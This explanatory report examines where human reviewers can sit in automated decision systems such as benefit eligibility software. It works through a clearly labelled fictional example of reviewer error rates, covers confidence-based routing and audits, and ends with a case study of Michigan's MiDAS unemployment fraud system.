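# Where human review enters automated decision systems: effects on accuracy and accountability

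## The positions a human reviewer can take

An automated decision system is software that decides individual cases, or produces a score or recommendation that leads to a decision. Governments use such systems to assess benefit claims, hospitals to read scans, banks to grant or refuse credit, and employers to sift applicants. Some systems rely on machine learning, others on fixed rules written by a programmer. Many of the organisations that use them have a human reviewer, a person who can confirm or change the software's output for a case at some point in the process.

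A human reviewer may check every case or one in a hundred, and may do so before the decision takes effect or a year later. These choices affect how many mistakes reach people and who has to answer for them.

### One claim, six places for a human

In a hypothetical case, Marta, who works part-time in a bakery, applies for help with her rent. The scheme pays €300 a month to anyone who earns less than €1,500, and Marta correctly reports earning €1,200. She left a second job in the spring, but her former employer never reported this, so the tax register still lists the job and gives her income as €2,100. The agency's software compares her form with the register and outputs a refusal, even though she is entitled to the money.

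The agency could have a caseworker decide every claim with the recommendation in view. The caseworker opens Marta's file, sees "refuse: income above limit" beside the documents, and writes the decision herself. A Dutch tool called Avola works roughly like this. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports that Avola's entry in a public algorithm register describes it as decision support, with the final say left to the caseworker. One participant in that study objected that the entry could not show the conditions of the work. Caseworkers may be short of time, and if they depart from Avola's recommendation, they may have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check.

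Reading every file is expensive, so the agency might let the software settle the clear claims and send the rest to a caseworker. Routing is the rule that picks which cases reach a human, and it often depends on the software's own score. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, gives an example close to Marta's case, in which a welfare system should alert a human when income records conflict with the declared income. Under that rule, Marta's claim goes to a person. Under a rule that routes only low-confidence cases, it may not, since €2,100 is far above the limit and the software could score the refusal as near certain. The EDPS also warns that a system can detect high uncertainty and still proceed unless someone has built in a way to defer to a human. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow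 and colleagues, 2025) describes the same job in consumer lending and proposes "special case handling" as a separate human role. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the research, lists which cases should go to a human, and to which human, among the open questions.

The software can also draft a refusal letter that is sent only after an official signs it. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, sets a similar rule. The system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The rule is deliberately one-sided, since it does not prohibit grants that no human has seen. The practical difference between signing and deciding with a recommendation in view is that the signing official starts with a finished letter, while the caseworker still has to write one. Both are review before effect, because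 a human looks at the case before the decision affects the applicant.

Under supervision, decisions take effect without waiting for a person to approve them. The software sends its letters at midnight while a supervisor watches a dashboard and can halt the run. She would probably notice if refusals jumped from 20% to 60% of claims, but she would probably not notice an individual claim like Marta's.

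Suppose the letter goes out, and Marta misses a month's rent and appeals. The appeal officer calls her old employer and reverses the refusal the same afternoon. This is review after effect. It involves the one person who knows the facts, which the earlier positions often do not. But no human sees the case unless she appeals, and she might not if she assumes the computer must be right or cannot face the paperwork.

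The last position is the audit. Next year an auditor will draw 200 of the agency's 20,000 decisions at random and check them again, so Marta's case has a one in a hundred chance of being included. The audit gives the agency an estimate of its error rate that does not depend on who complained. As the EDPS points out, it cannot provide timely correction, because the decisions have already taken effect and people outside the sample may live with errors that nobody finds.

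### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually sort these arrangements under three labels. A human "in the loop" takes part in the individual decision. A human "on the loop" oversees a process that runs without her. A human "out of the loop" (some write "off") does neither. Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, matches "out of the loop" to quick, standardised, frequent decisions where a mistake does little harm, and "in" or "on the loop" to complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical stakes. Marta's claim fits neither description well, because it is one of thousands of routine claims with a fixed income limit, but she could lose the flat if it is wrongly refused.

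Authors define "in the loop" differently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term to three separate traditions. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human's responses help to train the model. The European Commission's definition, quoted by Züger and colleagues, requires human intervention "in every decision cycle of the system", which the Commission thought neither possible nor desirable. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) counts anyone involved in a particular decision, including people whom others would put "on" the loop and people with no real ability to influence the result. It uses this wide definition because lawmakers often install humans who have no such ability.

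"On the loop" is used even more loosely. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, reserve it for a human who steps in on exceptions, and use "over the loop" for someone who reviews overall performance. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, uses "on the loop" for someone who supervises aggregate behaviour. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies it to a setting where people review the system periodically. The term can therefore cover both a caseworker who receives Marta's conflicting records before any letter goes out and an auditor who spot-checks last year's files. The caseworker can prevent the missed rent, while the auditor has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of learning about it.

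Decades earlier, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) had set out a finer scale, with ten levels of automation, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles. The scale runs from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts without consulting anyone. Later scales, such as the numbered levels for self-driving cars, follow the same idea.

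Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the ladder obscures a difference in kind between its fifth and sixth levels. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead, so the process runs by default. Suppose the agency's official is off sick. If her approval is required, Marta's refusal is delayed, but Marta also gets no money in the meantime. If the official has a 24-hour veto instead, the refusal goes out the next day.

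Asking what happens when the human does nothing separates the six positions better than the three labels do.

| Position | Cases the human sees | If the human does nothing | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding with the recommendation in view | All | No decision | In |
| Receiving routed cases | Those the rule selects | Selected cases wait; the others go ahead | In or on |
| Signing before effect | All, or all refusals | The decision does not take effect | In |
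| Supervising | The flow, seldom single cases | Decisions take effect | On |
| Hearing appeals | Those that people contest | The decision stands | None settled |
| Auditing | A sample | Decisions stand and errors go uncounted | On |

Two rows do not fit a single label. With routing, the human is a gate for some claims and absent from others, so the label depends on which process is being described. Baum and Laux accept such mixtures. Their example is a car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, chooses a route that the driver can override, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Appeals are harder to classify. Delayed oversight in Baum and Laux's scheme is meant to affect the system's future behaviour, whereas an appeal officer corrects one past decision and may leave the software unchanged.

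### Two kinds of error

The agency's software can refuse money to someone who is entitled to it, as with Marta, or grant money to someone who is not. The technical terms for these errors are false positive and false negative, but which is which depends on what the system looks for. A false positive is an innocent person under suspicion in a fraud detector, but an undeserved payment in an eligibility check. The harm also differs by field. The EDPS contrasts a bank that blocks a legitimate transaction, which annoys a customer, with a missed breast cancer, which may kill a patient.

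Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Crootof and colleagues note that tuning a classifier to find more of the real cases typically also produces more false alarms. If the agency relaxes its test to refuse fewer people like Marta, it will probably pay more people it should have refused.

Reviewers in different positions see different errors. Appeals almost exclusively reveal wrongful refusals, because Marta has a reason to appeal and someone who receives €300 a month by mistake does not. An official who signs only refusals never sees a wrongful grant, while a random audit can find both kinds of error. Because a reviewer's position affects which errors she sees, the reversal rate (the share of reviewed or appealed decisions that the reviewer changes) is a poor guide to the error rate of all decisions. Once an output reaches a reviewer, the result depends on the reviewer's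 catch rate (the share of wrong outputs she corrects) and false override rate (the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes).

### Automation bias

A reviewer with the evidence in front of her may still agree with the machine because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would other evidence. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with an AI's suggested classification. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and even experienced radiologists were affected.

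High agreement between reviewers and a tool does not by itself show that the reviewers are checking its output. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That figure could come from officers who follow the tool without thinking, or from officers who check every case and find that the tool is usually right. Distinguishing between the two requires examining what officers did in cases where the tool was wrong.

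Reviewers also defer for reasons other than trust. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions officials who lack the time, context or skills to do anything but approve, and others who follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. Avola's caseworkers may have a simpler incentive to agree, since they have to write a report only when they disagree. Training people to be sceptical will not remove that incentive.

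As one remedy, the EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. Baum and Laux treat this independence as separate from the reviewer's position. Two officials with the same power over Marta's claim may differ in whether they form a view from her documents or from the software's summary of them. The legal idea of meaningful human involvement addresses the same worry by requiring that reviewers have the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result.

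### Causing a decision and answering for it

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) take their model of accountability from the governance scholar Mark Bovens. In this model, an actor must explain its decisions to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a professional body, which can question the explanation and impose consequences.

People can help cause an outcome without having to answer for it. Marta's old employer helped cause her refusal by failing to file a form, and so did whoever decided that the register should take precedence over the claimant's own statement. If Marta goes to a tribunal, the agency will appear there rather than either of them. The agency may then discipline the official who signed the refusal, even if she had one minute for the file and no access to employment records. The official would then be accountable for an error she had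 little means of preventing.

Cobbe and colleagues add that a forum can only judge what it can reconstruct. Organisations therefore need records of the whole process, from the commissioning of the system to the effects of its decisions, but the people running it may not think to keep them. Without a log of what was on an official's screen, for example, a tribunal cannot tell whether she overlooked the evidence or never had it.

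### Why keep a human at all

Crootof and colleagues list nine possible reasons for putting a human into an automated decision system, and complain that policymakers rarely say which one they have in mind. The most obvious is correction, which covers plain mistakes, biased results, and outputs that are sound in general but wrong for the person. In their example of the last, a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment assumes that blood transfusions are available, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will not accept one.

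Other reasons for human review would apply even if the software never erred. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that a system may classify every benefit claim correctly while claimants have no meaningful way to challenge the rule behind it. A human can give reasons, which lets the claimant decide whether to accept or contest the result. Some evidence suggests that people care who decides. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which the perceived legitimacy of a decision fell as AI involvement rose, though it depended far more on whether someone had gathered the data for that decision or a third party had aggregated it.

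Another reason to involve a human is respect for the person. On the strong version of this view, a serious decision by a machine treats someone as an object, and a human's presence is itself a form of respect. The weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find easier to accept, values the human for what she does, such as listening to Marta's explanation. A further reason is accountability, the wish to have somebody answer for the result. Crootof and colleagues think a human can legitimately carry that responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Their remaining five reasons for involving a human are to provide a backstop when the system breaks down, slow it down, show that something has been done, preserve jobs, and help users deal with the software.

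These reasons favour different positions. To correct Marta's refusal before it costs her a month's rent, the agency needs a reviewer who sees her case before the decision takes effect and can change it. Someone whose job is to explain decisions needs to understand how the software reached them but, as Crootof and colleagues observe, doesn't need the power to alter them. A reviewer who is there only to take the blame doesn't need that power either. An appeal gives Marta a hearing and a person who must give reasons, but it comes late. An audit may improve the system for thousands of later claimants but does nothing for her dignity. Supervision suits a reviewer meant as a backstop, and a compulsory signature suits the aim of slowing the process down.

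The reasons for involving a human can also conflict. Crootof and colleagues think it may be right to keep a judge at the centre of sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better, accepting some loss of accuracy to preserve dignity and the giving of reasons. They are warier of professions that defend their jobs by claiming to correct errors, because that argument draws attention away from the alternative of demanding better software.

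## How the position changes the number of errors: a worked example

Suppose Marta's agency receives 10,000 applications, of which it should refuse 1,000 and grant 9,000. The software refuses 900 of the 1,000 and pays the other 100 by mistake. It also refuses 450 people who, like Marta, are entitled to the money. That makes 550 errors, or 5.5% of all applications.

The agency's reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong outputs she sees (her catch rate) and makes 4% of the correct ones wrong (her false override rate). All these numbers are fictional. For simplicity, the calculation treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant as equally bad, and assumes the reviewer's two rates stay the same wherever the agency puts her and however many files she reads.

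### The same reviewer in different positions

If the reviewer has to sign every refusal before it takes effect, she sees all 1,350 refusals, of which 450 are wrong. She corrects 270 of the wrong ones and misses 180. She also overturns 36 of the 900 correct refusals, which turns them into wrongful grants. She never sees the software's 100 wrongful grants. The total is 180 + 36 + 100 = 316 errors.

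Two other positions each need another assumption. With routing, the agency sends her the 1,000 cases where the software's decision is least certain, and these contain 60% of its errors, or 330. With appeals, objections come from 10% of the people who were refused, and those with a good case are no more likely to object than the rest, so 45 of the 135 appeals are justified.

| Position | Reviews | Errors she never sees | Wrong outputs she misses | Correct outputs she spoils | Total errors |
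|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 550 | 0 | 0 | 550 |
| Every case before effect | 10,000 | 0 | 40% of 550 = 220 | 4% of 9,450 = 378 | 598 |
| Refusals only, before effect | 1,350 | 100 | 40% of 450 = 180 | 4% of 900 = 36 | 316 |
| The 1,000 least certain cases | 1,000 | 220 | 40% of 330 = 132 | 4% of 670 ≈ 27 | about 379 |
| Appeals by 10% of those refused | 135 | 505 | 40% of 45 = 18 | 4% of 90 ≈ 4 | about 527 |

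Supervision has no row because a supervisor watching a dashboard seldom judges single cases.

Reviewing every case takes the most work, and it is the only arrangement that produces more errors than no review. Of the 8,650 grants, only 100 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 60 of those, but she also refuses 342 people whom the software had rightly approved. Reading the grants therefore adds 282 errors, raising the total from 316 to 598.

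Appeals barely change the total because so few cases reach the reviewer. Even if all 135 appeals came from people who had been wrongly refused, she would correct only 81 errors and leave 469. Real appeal rates can also be far below 10%, as they are in US health insurance. The 27 people whose wrongful refusals she corrects have already gone without the money for a while, and a count of final errors leaves out that delay.

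The totals also don't show which kind of error remains. Reviewing everything raises wrongful refusals from 450 to 522 and lowers wrongful grants from 100 to 76, which is worthwhile only if the agency considers a wrongful grant more than three times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Reviewing refusals alone cuts wrongful refusals to 180 and raises wrongful grants to 136, which is worthwhile if the agency considers a wrongful grant less than 7.5 times as bad. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), a framework for checking payments, also weights the two kinds of error separately. It counts the value of the fraud that gets through and applies a separate weight to legitimate payments that the system blocks.

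### The break-even rule

Whether review helps depends on how many wrong outputs there are in the pile. Let e be the error rate among the cases a reviewer sees, c her catch rate and w her false override rate. Out of N cases, e·N are wrong and she corrects c·e·N of them. The other (1 − e)·N are right, and she spoils w·(1 − e)·N of those. N cancels out, so review reduces errors only if

c·e > w·(1 − e)

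Dividing by e gives the lowest catch rate at which review does not increase the number of errors, w·(1 − e)/e. For all 10,000 cases, e is 5.5%, so the reviewer would have to catch 0.04 × 0.945/0.055, or 69% of the errors. She catches 60%, so her review adds more errors than it removes. One in three refusals is wrong, so the threshold for refusals alone is 0.04 × 2, or 8%. For grants alone it is 342%, so even a reviewer who caught every wrongful grant would add more errors than she removed if she still overturned 4% of the correct ones.

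A much weaker reviewer can therefore still be useful if she reviews only refusals. If her catch rate fell to 20%, she would miss 360 of the 450 wrongful refusals. Adding the 36 refusals she wrongly overturns and the 100 wrongful grants she never sees gives 496 errors, compared with 550 without review. If she read every case instead, there would be 818 errors.

The finding that reviewing every case adds errors is less robust. If the original reviewer's false override rate were 3.5% instead of 4%, she would correct about as many errors as she introduced across all 10,000 cases. An agency would need to know its reviewer's error rates precisely to be confident whether reviewing every case would add errors or remove them.

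By the same rule, with these two rates, review reduces errors only when e, the share of outputs that are wrong, is above 6.25%. A reviewer who reduces errors with one system can therefore add errors with a more accurate one. If the agency bought a system that made 200 errors in 10,000 cases, the same reviewer, reading every case, would miss 80 of those errors and create 392 new ones, more than doubling the total to 472.

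In the three arrangements that help, about a third of the cases she reviews are wrong, so each arrangement prevents roughly one error for every six reviews. The total number of errors prevented differs only because she reviews 1,350 cases in one, 1,000 in another and 135 in the last.

Review also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a version of the rule that includes this cost. Review is worthwhile if it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. In the example, 33% of refusals are wrong before review and 16% after it, so reviewing them is worthwhile if a review costs less than about 17% of what an error costs. If an error costs €300, one month of Marta's rent help, the agency should be willing to spend up to €52 on reviewing each refusal. Reviewing all 10,000 cases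 would not be worthwhile at any price.

Experiments suggest that adding a person to a good system often lowers its performance. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but in experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. An earlier review by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found losses where the AI alone beat the human and gains where the human was better. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agency, but it is a reason not to assume that adding a person can't hurt.

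### Routing by confidence

Many systems give each output a score meant to show how likely it is to be right. The agency picks a threshold, lets outputs above it take effect and sends the rest to a person. A higher threshold means more reviews and, if the scores are reliable, fewer errors among the cases nobody checks. Breast screening programmes have similarly used software scores to decide how many radiologists read a scan.

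*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two thresholds. The software decides the cases at either end of the scale, and a human decides those in the middle, within a fixed review budget. Its formula counts false positives only among the cases that the software accepts without a human, which amounts to assuming that the human never creates one. Assuming a perfect reviewer would change the ranking in the worked example. Reviewing everything would leave no errors, reviewing only refusals would leave 100, routing would leave 220 and appeals would leave 505.

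Routing works well when the software's confidence tends to be lower in the cases it gets wrong. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a tool for spotting AI-written peer reviews. The tool's confidence averages 0.91 when it is right and 0.72 when it is wrong. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, it handles 79% of cases automatically and gets 94.7% of those right.

The assumption that routed cases hold 60% of the errors has a rough parallel in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026). In that paper, the software made about 1,425 errors in 5,000 cases, and a checking layer that set aside 27.7% of the cases captured about 60% of the errors. The paper estimates that reviewers would correct 603 errors if they caught 70% of those sent to them, but no clinician tested that estimate, and it leaves out any correct outputs that reviewers might make wrong. The example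 assumes that Marta's agency does better, capturing the same share of errors in only 10% of its cases. If its 1,000 routed cases held 30% of the errors instead, the total would be about 484 errors. If the agency picked the 1,000 cases at random, the total would be 555, slightly more than with no review.

This kind of routing misses errors that have high confidence scores. The score usually comes from the same data as the output, so a bad record, like Marta's entry in the tax register, can produce both a wrong answer and a high score.

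Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how common such errors are when small language models answer numerical questions about company filings. Wang took every question a model got wrong, plus a random sample of those it got right, and had the model answer each one eight more times. An answer counted as confident if all eight repeats matched it. On one of the two question sets, between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. Wang then ranked answers by each model's own assessment of whether it was right and simulated sending the least trusted 20% to a human. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, this caught 36% of all errors but only 7% of the confident ones. Choosing answers at random would have caught about 20% of either. A detector trained on the model's internal activity raised the share of confident errors caught to 26%, but it requires access to the model's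 internals and transferred poorly from one question set to the other.

Asking a second system doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because two systems can make the same mistake. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026), two language models wrongly agreed that 46 records had no match. Those 46 labels were accepted and were not among the 367 cases set aside for review.

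The same threshold can also flag very different shares of cases in different setups. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight configurations of GPT-4o sort UK parliamentary questions by topic, and flagged every answer with a score below 0.99. Accuracy hardly differed, at 68% to 70%, but the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Some of this variation may come from how Yorke extracted the scores, since in configurations that reasoned first, the score could come from a point before the final answer. An agency could easily make the same mistake, and its written policy that "a human checks uncertain cases" would be the same whether people checked 0.9% of cases or 41.0%.

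An agency can instead route cases using evidence other than the software's confidence in its own answer. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated two ways of doing this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, before payments go out. One uses a statistical model to rank households by their risk of a payment error. The other uses an AI tool to read each file and flag specific discrepancies, such as a payslip that doesn't match the wage a caseworker typed in. The tool can't flag a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file points to it, but a risk model may still rank the household as high-risk.

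Of 27 jurisdictions with error rates of 6% or more, flags alone brought 19 below 6%, the risk model brought 25 and a combination of the two brought 26. Where both the risk model and the combination succeeded, the risk model typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combination. These results depend on the assumption that reviewers catch 80% of errors when a flag tells them where to look and 50% when they have to search. As described, the simulation also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. The worked example suggests that this is optimistic, especially for a programme that checks many correct cases.

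### What an audit adds

Marta's agency can't see the totals in the table, only how often its reviewer changes an output, and this reversal rate can mislead in either direction. If she reads every case, she changes 708 outputs, or 7.1%. More than half of those changes are her own mistakes, but a manager might take the rate as proof that she is finding the software's mistakes. If she reads only refusals, she reverses 23% of them, although 33% are wrong.

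To estimate the real error rate, the agency can draw 500 of the 1,350 refusals at random and investigate them thoroughly. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the sample size. With p at one third and n at 500, the margin is about 4 percentage points. It is actually a little smaller, because the sample covers a large part of all refusals. The agency would learn that roughly 29% to 37% of its refusals are wrong, which is enough to show that reviewing them is worthwhile.

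Rare errors are harder to measure. A sample of 500 grants would contain about six wrongful ones, and the resulting estimate for all 8,650 grants could be anywhere from about 20 to 180. Even if the sample contained no errors, there could still be some 50 wrongful grants in total, by Lonkar's rule of thumb that zero errors in n cases puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n. To show that an error rate is below one in a thousand, an auditor would need about 2,995 cases without a mistake. These formulas also assume that the cases are independent. If Marta's old employer failed to report thirty departures, the thirty resulting refusals have a single cause, and the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

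An audit also has to be more careful than the review it measures. An auditor with the same 60% and 4% rates as the reviewer would find fault with only 23% of refusals and report that as the error rate. According to Chohlas-Wood, SNAP's auditors interview the household again and gather new information about its circumstances. From October 2027, states with an audited error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the benefit costs. But the audit samples only households that receive benefits, so someone refused outright, like Marta, would not appear in it.

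The sample should also include cases that no human has reviewed, because an audit of only the review queue would miss the 46 shared mistakes in the merchant data. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* sensibly counts audits as part of the human workload, since they take staff time. Auditing the 500 refusals would take more reviews than all 135 appeals. The audit would correct few errors directly, but it could reveal that the tax register is causing many of the wrongful refusals, which the agency could then fix at the source.

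### Planted errors

The break-even rule is useful only if the agency knows c and w. The agency can measure them by slipping cases with known answers into the reviewer's normal work. Suppose it plants 200 wrong outputs and 200 correct ones, and removes them before any letters go out. If the reviewer corrects 120 of the wrong outputs and changes 8 of the correct ones, her catch rate is 60% and her false override rate is 4%.

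The test estimates the catch rate to within about 7 points, which is precise enough to decide whether to review refusals, where the threshold is 8%. But the decision on reviewing every case depends on whether the false override rate is above or below 3.5%, and the test places that rate only between about 1% and 7%. Estimating it to within half a point would take about 5,900 correct cases.

Airports have used planted errors for years. Their software projects images of bombs, guns and knives onto X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a hit rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

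However, when 51 screeners rated 600 of these fake images, they judged 34% to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners recognise some fakes by their flaws, the 88% overstates how well they would find a real weapon. A benefits agency could reduce this problem by planting copies of errors that its audits had found.

Realistic errors can be hard to create. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to delete facts from clinical notes to see whether AI checkers would notice. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed their quality checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still recoverable or the note no longer read naturally. The AI checkers were much worse at noticing missing facts than false ones, whereas physicians in another study the paper cites caught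 both at about the same rate.

Some tests measure only half of what the break-even rule requires. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best AI reviewing system caught 71 and the worst 30. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that caught 71 errors by flagging half of all sentences would score as well as one that flagged only those 71 errors.

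### When the reviewer's rates change

The worked example gives the reviewer the same catch rate whether 5.5% or 33% of her cases are wrong, but real people's catch rates change with how common errors are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. The rarer the cancerous cells, the larger the share that students missed and the fewer false alarms they raised. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. Taking a majority vote among several students made this worse, because most of them tended to miss the same cells.

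Planted errors can shift these rates too. In a second experiment, 290 users of a medical labelling app received feedback on some images but not on others. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images from 20% to 50% made users miss fewer cancerous cells in the other images and raise more false alarms, even though the mix of those images had not changed. An agency that plants many errors may therefore make its reviewers more suspicious than usual and measure rates that differ from those in their normal work.

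It is hard to predict whether this makes reviewing every case better or worse. A reviewer who seldom sees an error will probably catch a smaller share of them, but she may also override fewer correct outputs. If her catch rate fell to 45% and her false override rate to 2%, reviewing all 10,000 cases would leave about 492 errors, fewer than the software makes alone.

Workload is likely to be a tighter constraint. At ten minutes a file, the reviewer needs 225 hours to read the 1,350 refusals. If the agency asked her to read all 10,000 applications in the same time, she would have 81 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to call Marta's old employer.

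## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: decisions with and without an investigator

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer program to decide whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. The program handled many cases by itself, from first suspicion to final demand, and passed others to an investigator. The state later rechecked both groups, which produced error figures for the same system with and without human review before the decision.

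Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The software company FAST Enterprises built it, and the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions managed the project. MiDAS used no machine learning. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by people accused of fraud, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes it as running on "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency supplied.

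### How MiDAS found fraud

A case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS compared someone's benefits with employers' wage records and found a mismatch. The wage records covered whole quarters, but people claim benefits by the week, so MiDAS divided the quarter's wages by 13. Judge Batchelder gives an example in a dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a 2023 federal appeals case. A woman collects benefits in January, finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS would credit her with $100 in every week of the quarter and treat her January benefits as improper. The method could flag people simply for finding work soon after they stopped claiming.

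MiDAS then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and, with eight answers to choose from, why she believed she was entitled to benefits. The program ignored a "no" to the question about intent. If she ticked "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or certified her claim, it found fraud. For four other answers, such as having reported net pay instead of gross, it required her to repay the money but did not find fraud. Only "Other" took her out of the automatic process.

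Failing to reply also counted as fraud. People had ten days to respond, or 14 if they corresponded on paper, and the US Department of Labor found that most of the automatic fraud findings came from a failure to respond. The form never used the word "fraud" or warned that not replying would be treated as fraud. MiDAS searched six years back, so its questionnaires often went to people who had stopped claiming long before, at old postal addresses or through online accounts they no longer had much reason to open. How many of them were unaware of the questionnaires is disputed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2022), the district court noted that someone had checked the account of the lead plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, 22 times between her first questionnaire and the fraud finding.

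Someone found guilty had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount and interest of 1% a month. Batchelder calculates that $400 in benefits could become a debt of $3,232 after four years. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take the money from her tax refunds and wages. The letters gave a phone number for questions, but state auditors found that the agency left more than 90% of the calls unanswered.

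### What the state found when it looked again

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It reviewed every fraud finding from the MiDAS period that the accused person had not appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who decided | Fraud findings | Share the agency reversed | Approximate number reversed |
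|---|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| An investigator, after the program started the case | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals. Altogether the findings concerned 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one case.

Michigan Public's *State review* reported a higher and better-known figure in December 2016, when the state had rechecked some of its fraud findings and judged 93% of them wrong. That recheck covered 22,427 cases that the program had decided alone. If all of them were among the 40,195 in the final review, the agency must have reversed about 75% of the rest. The 93% figure therefore applies to one large batch of automatic decisions and overstates the error rate of the whole system.

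The agency's May 2017 progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, gives a third figure, 47.5%. By then the agency had reviewed about half of the roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, and had reversed 6,872 of 14,454. In August it counted 22,589 cases that had gone to an investigator, so it had probably reclassified some in between. The final 44% comes from a complete review, but perhaps of a slightly different group.

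### What a reversal meant

According to the agency's August announcement, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to commit fraud. Fraud requires both an overpayment and an intention to deceive, and MiDAS could not judge intention. Someone overpaid $1,000 by mistake owed $1,000, but a fraud finding could raise that to $5,000 before interest.

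According to the May report, however, 72% of the reversals were made because the original findings relied on averaged wages. The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't do. Some of these people may well have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency could not prove it. Without weekly wages, it could hardly prove that it had overpaid them either, which is hard to reconcile with its later statement that most people had been overpaid. The report lists only 5% of reversals as made because there was definitely no overpayment.

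The 85% and 44% figures are therefore best read as the shares of accusations the state could not defend. The share of accused people who had done nothing wrong was probably lower, but the reviews do not report it.

### Did the investigators help?

The difference between 85% and 44% may not be entirely due to the investigators, because the cases were not assigned at random. Ticking "Other" took a claimant out of the automatic process, so investigators probably saw more people who had replied and explained themselves, while the program decided more of the cases where nobody had answered.

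The review also included only people who had received a fraud penalty, so the 22,589 cases exclude anyone an investigator cleared. The 44% is therefore the error rate among the accusations that investigators let through, and it doesn't show what share of the wrong accusations they caught. The state's figures are consistent with a catch rate of zero, if investigators approved everything and only 44% of the cases they received were wrong. They are also consistent with a catch rate of 86%, if the program's suspicions were equally bad in both groups and 85 of every 100 cases it sent to investigators were wrong. In that case, investigators would have had to clear about 73 of those 85 people to bring the error rate among the remaining accusations down to 44%, even if they never cleared anyone guilty.

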